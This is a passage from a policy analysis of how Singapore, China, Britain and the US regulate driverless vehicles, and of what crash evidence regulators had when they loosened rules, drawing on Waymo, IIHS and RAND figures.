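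In October 2026, Yeo Wan Ling, a member of parliament from the labor movement, said that taxi and private-hire drivers were increasingly anxious about their livelihoods (AsiaOne, *'Will there still be enough trips for our drivers?'*, 2026). Drivers may lose trips to robotaxis next year even if an aging workforce leaves too few drivers in ten years.

Singapore's government both promotes self-driving vehicles and judges their safety. LTA planned to buy the self-driving buses, helps design the tests, approves the vehicles, investigates their crashes and publishes their safety record. In September 2026 Waymo announced, in partnership with LTA and the transport ministry, that it would launch in Singapore in 2028, according to AsiaOne's *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (2026). LTA will presumably also decide whether Waymo's cars are safe enough.

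This arrangement has some advantages. An agency that runs the tests learns more about the vehicles than one that collects signed declarations, and a government that has promoted the service has reason to be careful, because a serious crash would embarrass it. LTA has also done more than promote the technology: it stopped tests twice in Punggol and canceled its own bus trial. But no independent body like the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, reviewed the Edgedale Plains collision, and the finding favored the technology the government was promoting.

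### The plan for a permanent law

On May 4, 2026, the government opened a consultation on a permanent law, taking comments until June 30. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore’s Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the government wanted to ensure safety while "supporting industry development and innovation".

The ministry proposed to regulate four parties: the company in charge of the technology, the fleet operator, the safety operator on board, and the remote operator. It asked how vehicle approvals, licenses, penalties and liability rules should divide responsibility among them in both tests and commercial services. If the incident at Edgedale Plains had injured a pedestrian, the victim would have needed to know which party to sue. The software began the maneuver, the officer interrupted it, ComfortDelGro had trained the officer,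 and another company might have written the software.

The other questions concerned:

- how insurers could pay victims quickly, keep premiums affordable and cover cyberattacks
- what data companies must protect, and what they must give to regulators and crash investigators
- who is liable when a crash happens as a private car hands control back to its driver

The Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body, discussed the proposals with 16 people in May. Its response, *SAL submission to public consultation on autonomous vehicles* (2026), called for further discussion of data residency, meaning the country where a company must store its data. This matters in practice in Singapore because foreign companies supply much of the technology.

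In October the government said it aimed to introduce the law in 2027, according to *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026), a report in Singapore's Malay-language newspaper, Berita Harian. That would be ten years after Parliament created the sandbox.

### China: national guidance, city permits

The foreign records that count towards approval in Singapore often come from China, where city governments decide how far a company's testing may progress. Under trial rules that three national ministries issued in 2021, a company tests on a closed site, then on public roads that local officials have selected, and then carries passengers or goods in a "demonstration". Before a demonstration, the vehicle must have driven at least 240 hours or 1,000 km (ten days at 100 km a day) on the roads it will use, without breaking traffic law or causing a crash.

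In December 2023 China's transport ministry added guidance for commercial services. It let fully automated taxis replace the onboard safety officer with a remote one if the city government agreed, the taxis stayed within a designated area, and each remote officer covered no more than three vehicles. Kok nevertheless described China in 2025 as having no clear national regulations and leaving cities to police the vehicles. The ministries have set outlines, but no national law settles questions such as liability. In Shenzhen, for example, the vehicle's owner is liable if nobody is at the wheel, while Guangzhou applies its existing laws.

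Beijing removed safety officers from its robotaxis in stages. In 2022 it let companies move the officer out of the driver's seat, first to the front passenger seat and later to the back. In March 2023 it allowed the first companies to carry passengers with no officer in the car, while one monitored it remotely. Each stage made it harder for the officer to intervene, so regulators could see how the cars performed with less help before they removed the officer from the car.

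Guangzhou, in southern China, has also set different rules for different places. Pony.ai has run a commercial robotaxi service since 2022 in Nansha, the city's southernmost district. When Singapore's transport minister visited in June 2025, its cars were driving there at up to 60 km/h with nobody from the company on board. In February 2025, Guangzhou also let Pony.ai charge for trips between the city center and places such as the airport, but only on set routes and with a safety driver, because the cars would use expressways, where robotaxis had little experience. In May, it let a WeRide bus run on a paid route in the center from 7 pm to 9 pm.

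So Guangzhou brought back the safety driver when the same company moved to harder roads. California's permits can also limit a service to certain roads, but the DMV had already approved driverless cars on freeways when Waymo ran into trouble there in 2026. Guangzhou's caution limits what Singapore can learn from the Chinese city's record. Kok pointed out that, until recently, the impressive safety figures of Pony.ai and WeRide came from areas far from the city center.

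China tightened its national rules for Level 2 driver-assistance systems in 2025. In March, three people died in a Xiaomi car whose driver had been using its assistance system until seconds before the crash. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems could do and to test them properly before updating the software. Because the change applied to Level 2 systems, it did not take away any city's power to permit robotaxis.

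Drivers have also resisted robotaxis. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to limit Apollo Go, a steeply discounted robotaxi service owned by the technology company Baidu. The following year, Singapore's minister took union representatives to Guangzhou.

### Britain: the law before the service

Britain passed its permanent law, the Automated Vehicles Act, in May 2024, before it had any commercial driverless service. Companies could already test on British roads under existing traffic law if a safety driver, in the car or outside it, was ready to take control. The Act creates a way to approve vehicles that drive themselves without a safety driver.

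It also sets a safety standard, which California, Arizona and Singapore have largely left to the regulator's or the company's judgment. The transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles, written so that approved vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make Britain's roads safer overall. Matching careful and competent drivers is a stricter requirement than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

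The standard will be hard to apply because crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody keeps separate figures for careful and competent ones. Officials will have to turn the phrase into tests and figures, a problem the California DMV could not solve in 2017. The Act still requires them to try, and it gives the public a benchmark for judging the result.

In Britain, each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the authorities can pursue that company, and a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drove. A service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee its trips. Britain names the responsible company before any crash, whereas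 California left that question to the courts.

The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information. Senior managers can also be prosecuted, and could face prison for withholding the kind of information Cruise withheld in 2023.

Local authorities have more power in Britain than in California. A company needs a permit to run a driverless service resembling a taxi, and the body that licenses taxis in the area, such as Transport for London, must consent. San Francisco asked for less power than this in 2023 and was refused.

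The British government originally planned to have the full system in place before allowing commercial pilots without a safety driver. In June 2025 it brought small pilots forward to spring 2026, using the Act's permits for passenger services, and said it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the first passengers would ride in driverless vehicles more than a year before companies could get vehicles approved against the new safety standard.

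## What part did the US federal government play?

In December 2026 the United States, unlike Britain, still had no national standard for how well an automated car must drive, so each state decided when cars could run without a safety driver. Federal officials influenced those decisions by publishing advice that states borrowed and by controlling whether a car could omit a steering wheel or pedals. From 2021 they also collected crash reports nationwide, including from states that required none.

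### Three sets of advice

NHTSA issued guidance on self-driving cars in 2013, 2016 and 2017.

| | May 2013 | September 2016 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to states | Allow testing only, with a licensed and trained driver in the seat | Set up an application process for tests, and leave vehicle performance to NHTSA | Do not turn the federal guidance into state law |
| Request to companies | None, since the advice was for states | Send a safety letter on 15 topics, four months before testing a new feature on public roads | Publish a self-assessment on 12 topics, with no waiting period |
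| Duty to answer | None | None, but NHTSA said it might create one later | None |

NHTSA's advice had little power to bind states. In 2013 the agency recommended allowing self-driving cars only for testing, but California's DMV kept working on the rules for public use that the state legislature had already ordered.

In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) came closest to asking companies to explain their methods before they tested. It listed 15 topics, including how a car detects objects, what it does when its system fails, how the company had tested it, and how it protects privacy. But a company could have described its methods for all 15 without reaching any particular level of safety. NHTSA also raised the idea of asking Congress for the power to approve automated vehicles before sale.

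The 2017 guidance, issued under a new administration, dropped privacy, ethics and vehicle registration from the list. Uber had not published a self-assessment before the Tempe crash, and no federal rule required one.

NHTSA's voluntary guidance still influenced state rules. California had planned to require a copy of the 2016 letter but backed off when NHTSA did. The Arizona governor's staff cited the 2017 guidelines when the state set its terms for driverless cars. NHTSA did not begin updating its technical guidance until July 2026, when it proposed adding advice on remote assistance and on how cars should behave around emergency crews, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

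### The 2021 order on crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Reporting was now mandatory. A crash counted if the automated system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They had to report minor crashes monthly for systems of Level 3 or above, but only serious crashes for Level 2 systems. In 2024 Cruise received a $1.5 million penalty for submitting incomplete reports under the order.

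NHTSA published the first results a year later. They showed 130 crashes involving automated driving systems in about ten months, and 392 involving Level 2 systems. For the first time, the public could see data on these crashes from Arizona and other states that did not collect it themselves.

The order did not require companies to report their mileage, so nobody could turn these counts into crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, was still complaining about this in 2026, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The institute also pointed out that robotaxi companies report many small bumps that a human driver would never report, so raw totals can make robotaxis look worse than they are.

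The reports also leave out cars that block emergency crews without crashing. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to the Reuters article *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026). San Francisco's fire department had reported the same problem three years earlier.

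Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new Automated Vehicle Framework on April 24, 2025. *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* (Loyola, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, recounts that he justified it by citing an "innovation race with China". The framework kept the crash-reporting order, with a commitment to simplify it. From June 2025, companies had five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer had to report minor ones that caused less than $1,000 of damage.

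Leaving out scratches makes the reports a little easier to compare with those of human drivers, but it also removes some early signs of faulty software. The amendment did not address the missing mileage.

### The Zoox exemption

Federal vehicle standards are written on the assumption that a human will drive. Waymo, the largest operator, uses cars that have steering wheels and pedals and needed no test exemption from these standards, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Loyola's claim that self-driving cars can use American roads only under limited test exemptions is therefore wrong for Waymo.

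Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, built a car with no steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, the first for American-built vehicles. The April framework had opened the exemption program to such vehicles. NHTSA's letter barred Zoox from earning revenue from rides in the cars.

To charge passengers, Zoox needed a second kind of exemption, which lets a manufacturer put a limited number of non-compliant vehicles on the market. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is as safe as a compliant one and that the exemption is in the public interest, according to NHTSA's June 2025 announcement of a faster application process. Duffy said at the time that decisions had been taking years. NHTSA opened Zoox's application to public comment in March 2026 and granted it on July 30.

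The notice of the grant from NHTSA (2026) exempts the car from parts of eight standards. They cover:

- windshield defrosting and windshield wiping (two standards)
- lights
- rear visibility
- brakes
- window glass
- protection of passengers in a crash (two standards)

The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles each year. Zoox had 105 vehicles on public roads that month, so the limit was not an immediate obstacle. Amazon hopes to eventually build as many as 10,000 vehicles a year.

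NHTSA's finding of equal safety concerns the vehicle's equipment more than its driving. Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but added, "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the campaign group that had objected to California's rules in 2017, told the Associated Press that Zoox had offered promises but no data showing that the cars could operate safely on public roads.

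NHTSA dealt with this doubt by attaching conditions. Zoox must send extra reports on crashes and on cars that stop where they should not. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures. It can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. This arrangement is closer to a state permit than anything Waymo has needed from NHTSA. Zoox, which removed the steering wheel, therefore faced more federal scrutiny than Waymo, which removed only the driver.

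Akintola worried in the libertarian magazine Reason that building oversight around Zoox could lead to regulatory capture. NHTSA will at first learn about cars without manual controls mainly from Zoox. But other companies can also apply for exemptions, and the agency was already reviewing Robomart's application for a low-speed driverless vehicle.

The exemption did not replace any state or local permission. According to EVWire, Zoox planned to start paid rides in Las Vegas and still needed deployment permits from the DMV and the CPUC in California.

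### Cars without brake pedals

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let robotaxis from any manufacturer operate without brake pedals. By the end of July it had also proposed updates to the standards on gear shifting, wipers, defrosters and tire placards, and it planned to revise those on mirrors and displays. In October it proposed special lights to show that a vehicle is driving itself, along with further changes to manual controls (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*).

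NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes this work. There is a good argument for that, because a pedal is useless in a car where nobody can reach it. But exemptions limit the number of cars, expire on a set date and require extra reporting. If the standards no longer require a pedal, a company can certify its own car without accepting any of these conditions.

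NHTSA plans to write the first federal standards for automated driving itself. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million project with an arm of SAE, the engineering society, to gather data for them. Morrison expects the standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, about six months before the project is due to end. If the pedal rule takes effect first, cars without controls could become more common before any federal standard covers how they drive.

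### Warning triangles and driverless trucks

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, had a similar problem with an older rule. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must set out warning devices such as reflective triangles on the road. If the truck is empty, nobody is there to do that. Waymo and Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and FMCSA refused in December 2024.

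Aurora later applied again, and FMCSA gave it a waiver from July 10 to October 9, 2026, while the application was pending (FMCSA, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2026). In October, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption, which self-driving truck companies welcomed. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, questioned whether the beacons were safe enough (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, 2026).

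Aurora had asked for an exemption that would cover more than its own fleet. In its notice of the application, FMCSA explained that other companies with Level 4 trucks could use the exemption after notifying the agency in writing. That makes it broader than Zoox's, which covers a single company's car, but narrower in substance, because it only replaces one piece of safety equipment. States still decide whether a truck may drive itself.

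FMCSA reversed its refusal after 22 months, during which the administration changed. Aurora's second application included safety analyses for the agency to review, so the reversal alone does not show that politics outweighed evidence.

### Bills to override the states

Congress had not passed a law on self-driving vehicles by mid-November 2026. Three bills would limit what states can do.

| Bill | Vehicles | Effect on state rules | Progress |
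|---|---|---|---|
| AMERICA DRIVES Act (H.R. 4661) | Trucks and other commercial vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 | Would override laws that require a person on board | Introduced July 2025; provisions moved into H.R. 8870 |
| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | Commercial vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 | Would let federal officials override some rules case by case | Passed committee 62–2 in May 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | Self-driving vehicles more broadly | Would limit state and local authority | Passed subcommittee 12–11 in February 2026 |

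Representative Vince Fong, who sponsored H.R. 4661, argues that conflicting state rules hold back trucking while the industry runs short of drivers. His office says that 35 states allow some testing or deployment of self-driving trucks, and it expects the shortage to grow from 80,000 drivers in 2021 to more than 160,000 by 2030. A driver shortage is a reason to want driverless trucks, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

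Fong's office describes the provisions in the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport funding bill, as a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers. The law firm Sidley reads them much more narrowly in *The BUILD America 250 Act*, which says the bill would extend an existing federal power over trucking rules to self-driving trucks. FMCSA could set aside a state rule that went beyond the federal one, but only after finding that it had no safety benefit, was incompatible with federal rules, or placed an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. The agency has rarely used this power. The bill would not cover most robotaxis because they are too small.

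In return, each truck maker would have to make a safety case that its truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver, and the transport department would have two years to write a safety standard. Remote staff would have to work from inside the United States, and school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a person on board, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Only a House committee had passed the bill, not the full House as the title suggests.

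Safety advocates say the bill would open the way to "untested" vehicles, Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The word is too strong, because the bill requires evidence of safety. But the manufacturer would certify its own safety case, so the advocates have reason to ask who would check it.

The SELF DRIVE Act has divided Congress more. Its sponsor, Representative Bob Latta, wants national standards to fill the gap in federal law (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she still expected a bipartisan agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told the subcommittee it had "grave concerns" about what it called a broad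 and unnecessary assertion of federal authority.

State officials want some consistency too, but not all of them want the federal government to provide it. Buckley and colleagues found that the association of state motor vehicle administrators favored clearer definitions and a structured permit process under a lead agency in each state. Other researchers they reviewed wanted a federal baseline, with states adopting uniform laws. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks in 2026, amid public resistance and some lawsuits.

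The best argument for state regulation is that states can act quickly on local problems, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. If a federal law took away such powers before NHTSA had a driving standard, recalls and investigations would be the main safeguards left.

Democrats won the House in November 2026, and campaigners urged them to abandon the transport bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, said he would not start from scratch. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, the new Congress that meets in January 2027 will still have to reintroduce it.

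States could lose some authority even if Congress does nothing. Under the 1966 law, once a federal vehicle safety standard is in force, a state may not keep a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. NHTSA has said it wants its work on automated driving to lead to "a single national standard" in place of the current patchwork. When it issues one, states such as California may have to defend their own rules requiring proof that a car drives safely.

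## What safety evidence did regulators have when they loosened the rules?

None of the regulators in this history had data from enough miles of driving to show how often driverless cars would kill someone. They could have learned something about injuries and minor crashes, but rarely cited such figures when they changed the rules. The best studies came later, and almost all are about one company, Waymo.

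### How many miles would be enough?

Deaths on the road are so rare that a fleet must drive very far before a record without deaths is good evidence of safety. If deaths occur at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). When r equals 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n miles without a death, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

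In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For 3/n to be that low, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars.

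Cruise had driven just over 3 million miles without a driver before the California vote of August 2023, according to Transport Topics. Even with no deaths, that was too few miles to rule out a death rate as high as one per million miles (3 divided by 3 million), or 100 per 100 million, about 90 times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had a 97% chance of driving that far without a death.

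Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so they give an answer sooner. The table shows the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has no such events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

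The first row assumes a perfect record, which a large fleet won't have, because other drivers will run into its cars. The second row allows for some crashes but assumes the fleet is only slightly better than human drivers. A bigger difference takes fewer miles to detect, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) also points out. By RAND's formula, a fleet with half the human injury rate could demonstrate the difference in roughly 16 million miles.

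According to Automotive Fleet, Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles of driving would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. That was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries, because Waymo's later results differed from the human average by much more than 20%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers in the San Francisco area were in about 1.3 police-reported injury crashes per million miles between 2022 and 2024, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have had about four such crashes over Cruise's 3 million miles. From those miles, regulators could have detected an injury crash rate several times the human rate, but they could have learned almost nothing about deaths.

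### Why disengagements don't fill the gap

California's DMV never defined disengagements precisely enough for companies to report them in the same way, according to Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). This limits the value of the yearly counts that the state required until 2026, although disengagements are far more common than crashes and counting them might seem a quicker way to judge safety.

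The number of disengagements a company reports depends on where it tests as well as on how cautious its safety drivers are. If two companies had identical software, but one tested in downtown San Francisco and the other in quiet suburbs, the first would probably report many more disengagements. It could lower its count by moving to the suburbs, without making its cars any safer.

Disengagements give some information about danger. Chen and Shladover cite research by Song and colleagues, who found that 68% of disengagements occurred in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. To use a disengagement as evidence, a regulator needs to know what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. Waymo has used simulation to estimate this, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* counts simulated collisions along with real ones over 6.1 million miles with safety drivers.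 This is more useful than a count of disengagements alone, but it depends on how accurate Waymo's simulator is.

Once the safety driver leaves, nobody in the car can take over, so the measure doesn't help compare the car's performance before and after.

### What regulators had and what they cited

The table separates the evidence that existed at the time of each decision from the evidence that the regulator gave as a reason.

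| Decision | Miles driven | Studies and tests available | What the regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, February 2018: driverless testing | At least 1.3 million by Google's cars, with safety drivers | Virginia Tech (2016) and an insurers' institute (2017), both on Google's cars | Rapid progress in the technology |
| Arizona, March 2018: terms for driverless cars | The state did not collect mileage | The same two studies | Progress in the technology and new federal guidelines |
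| California, August 2023: paid driverless rides across San Francisco | More than 3 million driverless miles by Cruise and more than 1 million by Waymo | Waymo's study of its first million driverless miles, and San Francisco's analysis of Waymo's crashes | For Waymo, no driverless injury collisions in California |
| Singapore, April 2026: public rides in Punggol | About 15,500 by Grab, with a safety officer | Official tests of the vehicles | Grab's mileage, passenger numbers and a passenger survey |

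By the end of 2015, Google's cars had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. Kalra and Paddock report that Virginia Tech researchers found the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but had driven too few miles to compare injuries or deaths. In 2017, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that the cars' crash rate was 64% lower than human drivers'.

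Both studies were relevant to the California DMV's 2018 decision, but they measured software and a safety driver working together, while the DMV was deciding whether to remove the driver. The Virginia Tech study was already available when the agency gave its reasons in March 2017, but the agency relied on progress in the technology instead.

More testing would not soon have shown whether self-driving cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo drove 4.1 million test miles from 2015 to 2019 and had 63 crashes, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). That period ended almost two years after California's decision. Even without a death in those miles, regulators could have concluded only that Waymo's death rate was less than about 67 times the human rate.

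Arizona had even less evidence when its governor issued his order in March 2018. Waymo reported 74,000 driverless miles in the Phoenix area for 2020, two years later, so the driverless record at the time of the order was probably very small.

In 2023 the CPUC cited Waymo's record of no driverless injury collisions in California, based on federal reports up to mid-March. But Waymo drove only about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, and about 2.5 million in all of 2023. Even if it drove a quarter of the 2023 total by the end of March, human drivers with the area's average crash rate would have had only about one injury crash over the combined distance. Having none was weak evidence that Waymo was safer than human drivers.

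San Francisco had used federal and state data to argue that Waymo's injury rate appeared to be higher than the human average. The CPUC rejected this analysis, objecting that the city had scaled up from an estimated 1.9 million miles to 100 million and compared the result with a national average for all kinds of roads. It also pointed out that the analysis seemed to rest on two collisions, both with a safety driver on board. Another car had hit the Waymo from behind in one, and Waymo said that its car had not touched anything in the other.

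These were good objections, but the first applied equally to the clean record that the CPUC found encouraging. Neither figure determined the CPUC's decision, because its rules did not require any particular safety record for approval.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) kept a safety officer on board, so it needed less evidence than a regulator that allows cars to run without one. It will need much more than 15,500 miles of driving before it removes the officers in Punggol.

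### What the crash studies found

Four months after the CPUC's vote, Waymo published its first comparison with human drivers that covered only its driverless cars. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to techyes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the reduction in the published research as 80%.

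Larger studies followed. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims, which other people make for damage or injury after a crash. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles in a scientific journal, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results. Teoh and colleagues published the IIHS study in July 2026. Waymo also updates its analysis regularly, most recently with data to June 2026.

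| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | Police-reported crashes | 68% fewer crashes a person would report, 81% fewer injury crashes |
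| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location and under-reporting | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths |

In the latest Waymo analysis, the company's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Human drivers would have had 841 more of these crashes over the same distance. The figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death for Waymo, against 58 for human drivers.

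Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. Chen and Shladover report that the software avoided or softened every crash except those in which another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car. The simulation provides some evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but not about new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

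The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo's work because Teoh and colleagues decided for themselves which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies report minor bumps that human drivers usually don't, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 of the 372 reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, counting doubtful cases as well as clear ones.

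Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on those judgments. Counting all 372 crashes would have put it at about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.1. It would rise to the human rate only if about 140 of the 308 rejected crashes had been wrongly rejected.

An error that large seems unlikely. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the authors rejected. If the authors had counted the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been more than 40% below the human rate.

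*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers had, so it didn't need mileage data. It used a language model to sort the federal crash descriptions, which come from every company required to report. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

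Jang also looked at the more serious rear-end crashes, using the reports' coded data instead of their descriptions. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. If driverless cars brake abruptly, more drivers may hit them, which would make this ratio look better than it should. The method also cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

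### How fair is the human comparison?

The two most recent studies of crash rates compare self-driving cars with different human crash rates for San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. One reason is that Waymo assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, and don't correct for unreported human crashes.

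Waymo still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either method. It reports 90% fewer in San Francisco, and the IIHS figures imply about 76% fewer. But for all crashes that a person would report, the IIHS found only 35% fewer in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, although that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

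All these studies compare Waymo with human drivers overall, including bad ones. This is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents if it replaces average drivers, but it doesn't show that the cars would meet Britain's stricter standard of a careful and competent driver. Swiss Re and Waymo also compared the cars with newer human-driven vehicles, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference.

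Empty robotaxis explain more of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes the IIHS counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its cars, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good reply, since airbag deployment is a sign of a serious impact. Empty cars can make the injury figures overstate how safely Waymo's cars drive, but they can't explain the whole reduction.

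The results also apply only to certain roads. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them to compare, so it couldn't have shown whether Waymo's cars were safe on the California freeways from which the DMV barred them in November 2026. The cities in the analysis also don't get much snow.

Waymo's researchers wrote or helped write three of the four studies in the table. Anyone can check their crash counts against the federal reports, and Waymo publishes the data behind its analysis. But the IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

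The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 of the crashes Jang examined, the coded data in the reports indicated that a self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. Jang's language model, given only the companies' descriptions, classified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in 7 of those 26. Counts based on the descriptions alone may therefore understate how often self-driving cars hit other vehicles.

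Waymo changes its software all the time, and its analysis combines every version since it began driving without safety drivers. More than 80% of the 271.3 million miles came after the end of 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent versions. But a bad update could make the cars more dangerous for weeks before it had much effect on a total that large. To catch such an update, a regulator would need crash rates for each version or for short periods.

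Waymo's record is also poor evidence about other companies. Chen and Shladover compared crashes in San Francisco up to August 2023, excluding freeways. Uber's human drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, but Cruise's had about 60. Chen and Shladover warned that the samples were too small to show whether self-driving cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Uber and the robotaxi companies also reported crashes under different rules.

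Those reporting differences cannot easily explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo, because both had to report even minor crashes. Chen and Shladover first submitted their paper nine days before the CPUC approved both companies, and presented it the following January, after Cruise had lost its permits. If the CPUC had made the same comparison, it would have had a reason to treat the companies differently.

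### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates don't capture the kind of interference that San Francisco's fire department reported in 2023. If a driverless car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in the car's crash record. Near misses, such as those in Punggol, don't appear either. A regulator needs separate counts of these events, along with the miles driven, to calculate how often they happen.

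Rates per mile also don't reflect how many miles the cars drive. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their safety benefit if they add enough traffic. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a train adds a car to the road, and the robotaxi may also drive empty to pick them up.

### Did the evidence come before the rules?

California and Arizona allowed driverless cars before there was strong evidence about their safety. Studies since 2023 suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on city streets, but regulators did not have those results when they made their decisions. Singapore tested its vehicles first, but they had still driven relatively few miles when it opened the Punggol shuttles to the public.

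Regulators could argue that nobody can measure how cars drive without a safety driver until a government allows it. The CPUC made a similar argument in 2023 when it refused to consider an environmental study first, saying "we need the data this step will generate". Kalra and Paddock also concluded that testing before public use could not settle how safe the cars were. They recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more.

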